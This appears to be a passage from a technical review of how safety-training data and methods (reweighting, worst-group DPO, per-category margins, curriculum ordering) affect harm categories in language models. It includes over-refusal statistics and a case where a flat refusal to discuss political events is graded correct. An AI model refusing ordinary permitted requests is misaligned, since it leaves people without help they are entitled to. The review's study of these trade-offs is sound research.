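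*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) generates prompts from the names of 314 detailed risk categories. These prompts succeeded more often than test cases written by people. Training on them would change both the difficulty and the coverage of the data, so either could explain a safer model. Success rates can also hide a loss of variety in the attacks, so *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking their distribution too.

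Grids and quotas also miss any harm that isn't on the list they are built from. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners often took their harm categories, and with them their idea of a diverse dataset, from datasets such as BeaverTails or from automated filters. A review in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts automated methods partly by whether their guidance about harm is explicit or implicit, and many use both.

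### What developers say they collect

Companies usually combine several sources of prompts. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, the company wrote prompts for specific safety categories with advice from safety experts and specialists in each field. It also gathered real questions from web documents and had an early version of its model generate variations on typical red-team attacks. The category-specific prompts are the most likely to help with rare harms, because variations on typical attacks will tend to reproduce the existing mix of categories and real questions reflect what people commonly ask.

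Experts are especially useful when the right answer isn't a refusal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help the model recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people towards professional care. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) presents the update as part of a longer effort that also included building better tests in this area.

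The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide. Failures therefore fell by 89% and 61%. Both figures are outside the range of 65% to 80%, so these results and that range probably come from different tests. Psychosis, initially the weaker category, improved more, but it also had more room to improve.

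These figures are strong evidence that a company can repair a weak category through concentrated effort, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a category's share of the data. They don't separate the effect of the experts' work from the effects of changing the amount of data and the definition of a good answer. They also don't measure how often the model began treating ordinary sadness as an emergency.

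Developers can also fix problems in a category without training. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal, but also some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It largely addressed these problems by changing the model's instructions on claude.ai, and said it was working on them in training for future models. Someone who tested only the finished product could easily attribute the effect of the new instructions to better data.

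Such weaknesses are easier to notice when a company tests each type of harm separately. Anthropic does this for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and election integrity, and it tests harmless requests alongside harmful ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported high safety on single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also found that the model sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than it should in conversations about reducing the harm of risky behaviour.

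### When more safety data makes a model less useful

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Equilibrate RLHF* that collecting as many safety examples as possible for every category can make a model "overly safe", which they describe as refusing more without understanding what makes a request harmful. They mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The table shows their results for Qwen2. The safety score is the share of safe answers to about 10,000 difficult requests collected from the company's search app, and the ability score is an average over tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

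| Training method | Safety examples | Safety score | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| DPO | 20,000 | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO | 60,000 | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| DPO, selected mix | 14,000 | 75.3% | 80.3% |
| Modified DPO, selected mix | 14,000 | 90.2% | 80.4% |

Tripling the data from 20,000 to 60,000 examples raised safety by less than seven points and lowered ability by more than eight. A model trained on a selected mix of 14,000 examples was nearly as safe as the one trained on 60,000, with no loss of ability. Switching to the modified version of DPO, which masks parts of the training signal, then added about 15 points to safety. Most of the full method's advantage over standard DPO on 20,000 examples therefore came from the change in the loss, and about five points came from the choice of data.

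Tan and colleagues sorted prompts by what made them risky and did not balance the selected mix by harm topic. Some prompts contained dangerous or forbidden content without bad intent, some showed bad intent without such content, and some had both. The researchers chose 10,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples, respectively, after trying various amounts, so part of the gain may come from tuning the mix to their tests. The trial is good evidence that the kind of example matters, but only indirect evidence about rare harm categories.

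The effect of more data also depended on the kind of prompt. For prompts with bad intent alone, about 3,000 examples were enough, and more made little difference. For prompts with dangerous content alone, safety kept rising as the researchers added up to 100,000 examples, but training alone never brought it to 90%. Tan and colleagues think the model lacked the necessary knowledge. For example, "acetomorphine" is another name for heroin, but it looks much like "acetaminophen", a common painkiller. When the researchers let the model look up information and check its own answers, its safety score on these prompts rose from 72.9% to 90.1%. If a model fails on an obscure drug, supplying the missing fact may help more than collecting more preference pairs about drugs.

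The ability tests measure over-refusal only indirectly, because a model could do well on school examinations and still refuse a harmless question about medication. The definition of over-refusal also depends on the safety rules. Tan and colleagues' safety requirements forbid comment on certain political events, and one of their examples gives a flat refusal to discuss such an event as the correct answer, which many people elsewhere would call over-refusal.

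One way to limit over-refusal is to collect both harmful prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) combines such harmless prompts with extra data for poorly covered areas. It uses political persuasion as its test case, because manipulation can be harmful while factual political information is legitimate. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) do something similar for a monitor for AI agents. They generate new cases for violation types with too few examples, and pair each unsafe case with a harmless one that differs in a single detail, such as who receives a file.

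## Trials of reweighting and per-category training targets

Collecting new examples for a weak category takes time and often experts. A developer can instead reweight the existing pairs, so that some count more in training than others. Ordinary DPO counts every pair equally, so each category affects the loss in proportion to its share of the data. Reweighting replaces those shares with weights that the developer chooses:

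$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta), \qquad \text{weight of one pair in category } k = \frac{w_k}{n_k}$$

The data has *K* categories, *n_k* is the number of pairs in category *k*, and ℒ_k is the average loss over those pairs. Inverse-frequency weighting sets the weight *w_k* on each ℒ_k to 1/*K*, so each pair in category *k* has weight 1/(*K n_k*).

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs in ten categories, with 100 pairs in one category and 1,100 in each of the others. With inverse-frequency weights, each rare pair counts 11 times as much as a common one, and so does each labelling error. DPO's own weighting can multiply this difference. A mislabelled rare pair at a margin of −3 would have about 220 times the weight of a common pair that the model has learned to a margin of 3.

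Uneven weights also make the average loss noisier. If the pairs are otherwise equally variable, the weighted average in this example is as noisy as an ordinary average over 5,500 pairs. A milder scheme weights each pair by one over the square root of its category's size. Each rare pair then counts 3.3 times as much as a common one, and the rare category's share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 3% instead of 10%.

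### Weights fade with long training

Statisticians have long used importance weighting to correct for samples that don't match the population they want to study. In large neural networks, it can make little difference. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs no longer clearly depended on the weights.

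A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger. As the scores grow, the loss comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary between the classes. In linear models, the boundary then settles as far as possible from those examples, so its position depends on where they lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that a repeat of the experiments supported the same conclusions.

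Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that stops the scores from growing without limit, restored part of the weights' effect. But the size of that effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, so a developer has to tune both the weights and the penalty, with no obvious rule for either.

Preference training rarely lasts long enough for the effect of weights to disappear completely. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally fine-tune it for three or four passes over the data, but the predictions of models trained with the most uneven weights took more than 100 passes to settle. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also distinguishes the long-run limit from training that stops earlier, when weights can still influence the margin.

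As a rough estimate from the DPO loss, if each category learned only from its own pairs, multiplying a category's weight by 11 would eventually add about log 11, or 2.4, to its margins, and further training would not change that amount. An extra 2.4 matters a great deal at a margin of 3 but very little at 30. Weights should therefore make some difference in a typical short DPO run, mainly by letting a rare category catch up sooner.

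### Training on the worst category

A category's frequency is only a stand-in for how badly the model handles it. Worst-group training uses the loss itself:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \mathcal{L}_k(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

The two forms are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight *α* goes to the worst category. The second is easier to train with, since the weights can shift gradually.

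Sagawa and colleagues studied this approach in image-recognition networks in 2019. Large networks pose the same difficulty here as with fixed weights, because once a network fits all its training data, every group's training loss is close to zero and even the worst group's loss provides little training signal. This is why the study's subtitle refers to "the importance of regularization for worst-case generalization".

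Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought worst-group training to DPO. Their groups were mostly people with different preferences, though they suggest that topics could serve as groups too. At each step, the program draws a pair at random and calculates its loss, ℓ. It then multiplies the weight of that pair's group by

$$e^{\,\eta\,\ell\,N/n_k}$$

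where *N* is the size of the dataset and η sets how fast the weights move. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, then updates the model, multiplying the pair's gradient by *α_k N/n_k*. The factor *N/n_k* makes up for how seldom the program draws from a small group.

That factor also makes the weights of small categories unstable. With η = 0.01 and a category that holds 1% of the data, one untrained pair doubles the category's weight before rescaling, and a mislabelled pair at a margin of −3 multiplies it by 21. Averaging over larger batches would help, but the loss on a category with 100 pairs and a few bad labels would still be a poor guide to which categories training should emphasize.

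Ramesh and colleagues first tested worst-group training on 300 artificial preference pairs from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, it did slightly better than inverse-frequency weights. When the groups differed only in difficulty, inverse-frequency weights had no effect because equal group sizes made the weights equal. Worst-group training had its clearest advantage over inverse-frequency weights when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

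They then trained Gemma 2B, an open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Worst-group training lowered the highest loss among the five countries and narrowed the gap between the best and worst. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, the two hardest groups were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so inverse-frequency weights would have given it less weight.

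This experiment differs somewhat from safety training, because people in different countries can prefer different answers to the same question, while harm categories mostly require similar behaviour on different questions. Ramesh and colleagues also measured losses and rankings of fixed answers, not what the model wrote. They acknowledge that the worst-group objective can be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they offer a setting for balancing worst-group and average performance.

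### A separate margin for each harm

Safety training often treats safety as a single quantity. Safe RLHF, for example, limits the average harmfulness of a model's answers and uses an adjustable multiplier to strengthen the penalty when the model exceeds the limit. SafeDPO adds one safety margin to the DPO loss, and *BSO* explains that this margin applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. With either method, a large improvement on hate speech could hide a failure on fraud.

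Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, give each harm category its own constraint. In general form, such a problem asks for the most helpful model that stays close to the reference model and keeps its unsafe behaviour in each category *k* below a limit τ_k:

$$\max_\pi\; \text{helpfulness}(\pi) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{unsafe}_k(\pi)\le \tau_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

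KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. Yang and colleagues start from a constrained problem of this kind and derive a version of DPO with an adaptive margin for each category. For example, while the model still gives unsafe answers about malware, the malware margin tightens, and the model must favor the safe answer over the unsafe one more strongly. The margin relaxes once the model's answers about malware are safe enough. Each category's margin adjusts separately.

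A simple way to add a margin is to replace −log σ(*m*) in the DPO loss with −log σ(*m* − δ_k), where *m* is the pair's current margin and δ_k is the extra margin for its category. The table compares the factor that multiplies a pair's gradient under this loss with the factor under a fixed weight.

| Pair's current margin | Ordinary DPO | Weight of 11 | Extra margin of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (such as a mislabelled pair) | 0.95 | 10.5 | 1.00 |
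| 0 (not yet learned) | 0.50 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| 3 (learned) | 0.047 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 6 (learned very well) | 0.0025 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

For well-learned pairs, adding a margin has nearly the same effect as increasing the weight. But the extra margin at most doubles the influence of an unlearned pair, and it hardly changes that of a mislabelled one. It mainly keeps learned pairs influencing training for longer. A category with few pairs and unreliable labels should therefore be safer with a margin than with a large weight.

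However, margins can't fix a category whose chosen answers are unsafe, because a wider margin would only strengthen the preference for one harmful answer over another. This is a concern in PKU-SafeRLHF, where most of the chosen answers failed Kumar and colleagues' safety check.

Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-training methods on two language models. They report that Cat-DPO improved helpfulness and harmlessness overall, and reduced both the variation in safety across categories and the gap between the best and worst categories. This is the most direct evidence that a per-category target can make safety more even. A comparison with a model trained with a single margin that adapted to the overall failure rate would strengthen this evidence, because tighter margins might help weak categories even if every category shared the same margin.

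### Presenting pairs in order of difficulty

Kumar and colleagues improved safety in rare categories without new data, category weights or category labels in training. Their method, Staged-Competence, reorders the preference pairs used in training and changes the reference model that DPO uses to measure progress.

First, the untrained model answers every prompt. A second, much smaller model turns that answer and the pair's two answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The difficulty score is a difference between two cosine similarities:

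$$s_i=\cos(e_{\hat y_i},e_{y_w})-\cos(e_{\hat y_i},e_{y_l})$$

Here *ŷ_i* is the model's own answer, *y_w* and *y_l* are the chosen and rejected answers, and *e* is the representation of each. A high score means the model already answers more like the safe example, so the pair is easy. The program sorts the pairs from easy to hard and splits them into three equal stages.

Within a stage, training starts with the easiest 1% of pairs and adds harder ones at a decreasing rate, with half of the stage's pairs available after a quarter of its steps. At the end of the stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model. This resets every margin to zero, so pairs in the next stage start with full weight even if the model has partly learned them. The model can also move further from its starting point than it could if it were tied to the original reference. Tran and colleagues had already found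 that a looser tie to the reference model helped with their weak category.

If Staged-Competence samples evenly from its growing pool of available pairs, the easiest pair in a stage appears about twice as often as under random ordering, the middle pair about as often, and the hardest almost never. It therefore trains less on the hardest pairs in each stage, while failure-based weighting would train more on them.

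Kumar and colleagues tested parts of the method separately. These averages cover the three models and three test sets:

| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Updated | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% |
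| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool in each | Updated | 9.9% |

The growing pool alone accounted for most of the improvement. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2% for all three models, so the gains did not come from refusing everything that looked risky. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points.

The harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others, a drop of roughly three quarters in both cases. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in the rare categories is nearly twice as large in percentage points. A method that removed three quarters of failures in every category would produce the same pattern, because the rare categories started with a higher failure rate.

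| Harm category | Rate after Staged-Competence | Reduction compared with standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 2.6% | 88% |
| Fraud and deception (rare) | 4.5% | 88% |
| Malware and cyberattacks (rare) | 3.8% | 84% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 1.4% | 80% |
| Physical harm | 1.9% | 77% |
| Economic harm (rare) | 8.2% | 75% |
| Political campaigning (rare) | 15.0% | 66% |
| Unqualified professional advice (rare) | 18.7% | 56% |
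| Adult sexual content (rare) | 9.3% | 52% |
| Privacy violation | 5.3% | 46% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 32.1% | 38% |
| Child sexual abuse (rare) | 0.0% | Already 0% |

Excluding the prompts that were not clearly harmful makes it look even less likely that the change especially helped rare categories. The failure rate for the named common categories then falls from 13.8% to about 2.3%, a reduction of 84%. Rare categories failed about twice as often as common ones before the change and more than three times as often after it. The gap still shrank from 16 to 5 percentage points, which is the relevant measure for someone counting harmful answers.

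The category results also look more favourable than the main results. Weighted by the number of test prompts, they imply that the overall harmful response rate fell from 21.6% to 5.6%, a 74% reduction. In the main results, which average three training runs per model, it fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, a 58% reduction. The category figures may come from the single runs that Kumar and colleagues report elsewhere, in which Qwen3 did unusually well. Its harmful response rate on AdvBench was 0.4% in the single run but averaged 9.7% over three runs.

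The benefit varied with the data and the model. On the larger and probably noisier set of BeaverTails pairs, Staged-Competence cut Qwen3's average rate from 58.5% to 23.2%, but Llama 3's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. Among Qwen3 models, the improvement over standard DPO grew with model size, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. These were single runs, and a trend over three small models is weak evidence about frontier systems.

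### Weighting by frequency or by failure

Inverse-frequency weights are fixed and easy to calculate, but they can give too much weight to the wrong categories. Kumar and colleagues' DPO models gave no harmful answers about child sexual abuse, the smallest category. Yet weighting the categories equally would make each pair in it count 29 times as much as a pair about illegal activity, where the models still failed about a fifth of the time. It would also not help with the weakness on adult content that Tran and colleagues found, because that category was not rare.

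Weighting by the model's current failures would handle both cases better, if the developer measures those failures well. Training loss is a poor measure. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports three attempts at DPO, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, yet its own answers did not change, even on four prompts from the training data. DPO compares two fixed answers, but a model writing freely may never begin the safe one. Weighting by loss would have treated this model as fully trained.

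Sampling and judging the model's answers avoids that problem but takes more work, and rare categories may have few prompts available for it. With 20 prompts and a true harmful response rate of 20%, the measured rate will typically be off by about nine percentage points, so weights adjusted after every measurement would partly reflect chance.

Failure-based weights can also stay high for a category because its labels are wrong. If a random 20% of a category's labels are flipped, no model can bring its average loss on new pairs below about 0.50, so worst-group training would keep favouring that category long after the model had learned all it could from it. Categories where people disagree about what a model should refuse pose a similar risk, and there the extra weight could cause over-refusal.

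A developer can combine both kinds of weight. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, did so for a 4-billion-parameter model that checks the actions of AI agents. Before the final stage of training, it wrongly flagged many safe actions. They used group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. They multiplied each training signal by two factors:

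$$c = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{2\,n_Y}\right), \qquad \omega = 1 + \lambda \times (\text{how far this class's accuracy lags})$$

The first factor is larger for whichever class, safe or unsafe, has fewer examples in the batch. |ℬ| is the batch size, *n_Y* is the number of examples in the class, and "clip" keeps the factor within set limits. The second factor is larger for the class with lower accuracy, and λ controls how much larger. The program ignores small differences in accuracy, which should reduce the effect of chance.

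This weighting cut the accuracy gap between safe and unsafe actions from 13.0 points with the unweighted method to 8.0. When the model guarded an agent, the agent completed up to 6.7 points more of its ordinary work, while attacks succeeded only 0.3 points more often. The result supports weighting by current failure, but the test covered only a classifier with two large classes. With a dozen harm categories and batches of 64, a category that held 1% of the data would be missing from about half of the batches and would usually appear only once in the rest, so a developer would have to track its accuracy over many batches.

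### Weights compared with new data

Reweighting cannot add kinds of requests that are missing from the data. If the fraud category has no prompts about fake charities, giving it ten times the weight only increases the emphasis on other kinds of fraud. In the example with 10,000 pairs, if a developer used repeated sampling instead of weights, the model would see each rare pair about 50 times in five ordinary passes over the data, making it more likely to memorise those 100 pairs. Repeated passes over the same data also did not improve Gao and colleagues' reward models.

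Byrd and Lipton tested something close to this in their cat and dog experiment. They removed some examples of one class, then tried to compensate by giving the other class less weight. Removing examples clearly biased the networks towards the larger class, and after long training the weights did not correct the bias. Two-class image recognition is much simpler than learning to refuse, but the result suggests that reweighting can't fully replace missing examples.

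Better training can sometimes make up for less data. Kumar and colleagues tested this in single runs on Llama 3 and Qwen3. With 75% of the preference pairs, Staged-Competence made both models safer than standard DPO did with all of them. With 50%, it was still better for Llama 3 but worse for Qwen3, whose average harmful response rate was 46%, compared with 33% for standard DPO on the full data. Under Staged-Competence, Qwen3's rate fell from 16% with 75% of the pairs to 4% with all of them. The amount of data and the training method evidently both mattered for Qwen3, although these runs removed pairs at random within each difficulty level, not from particular harm categories.

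None of these trials compares inverse-frequency weights, worst-group training, Cat-DPO, Staged-Competence and newly collected pairs on the same harm categories. A fair comparison would start from the same model and clean dataset, with several training runs for each method. The runs with new data would replace some existing pairs in common categories with new pairs in rare ones, keeping the total the same. Test prompts would need to include both familiar requests and kinds of request absent from the original data, where new examples should have their largest advantage.
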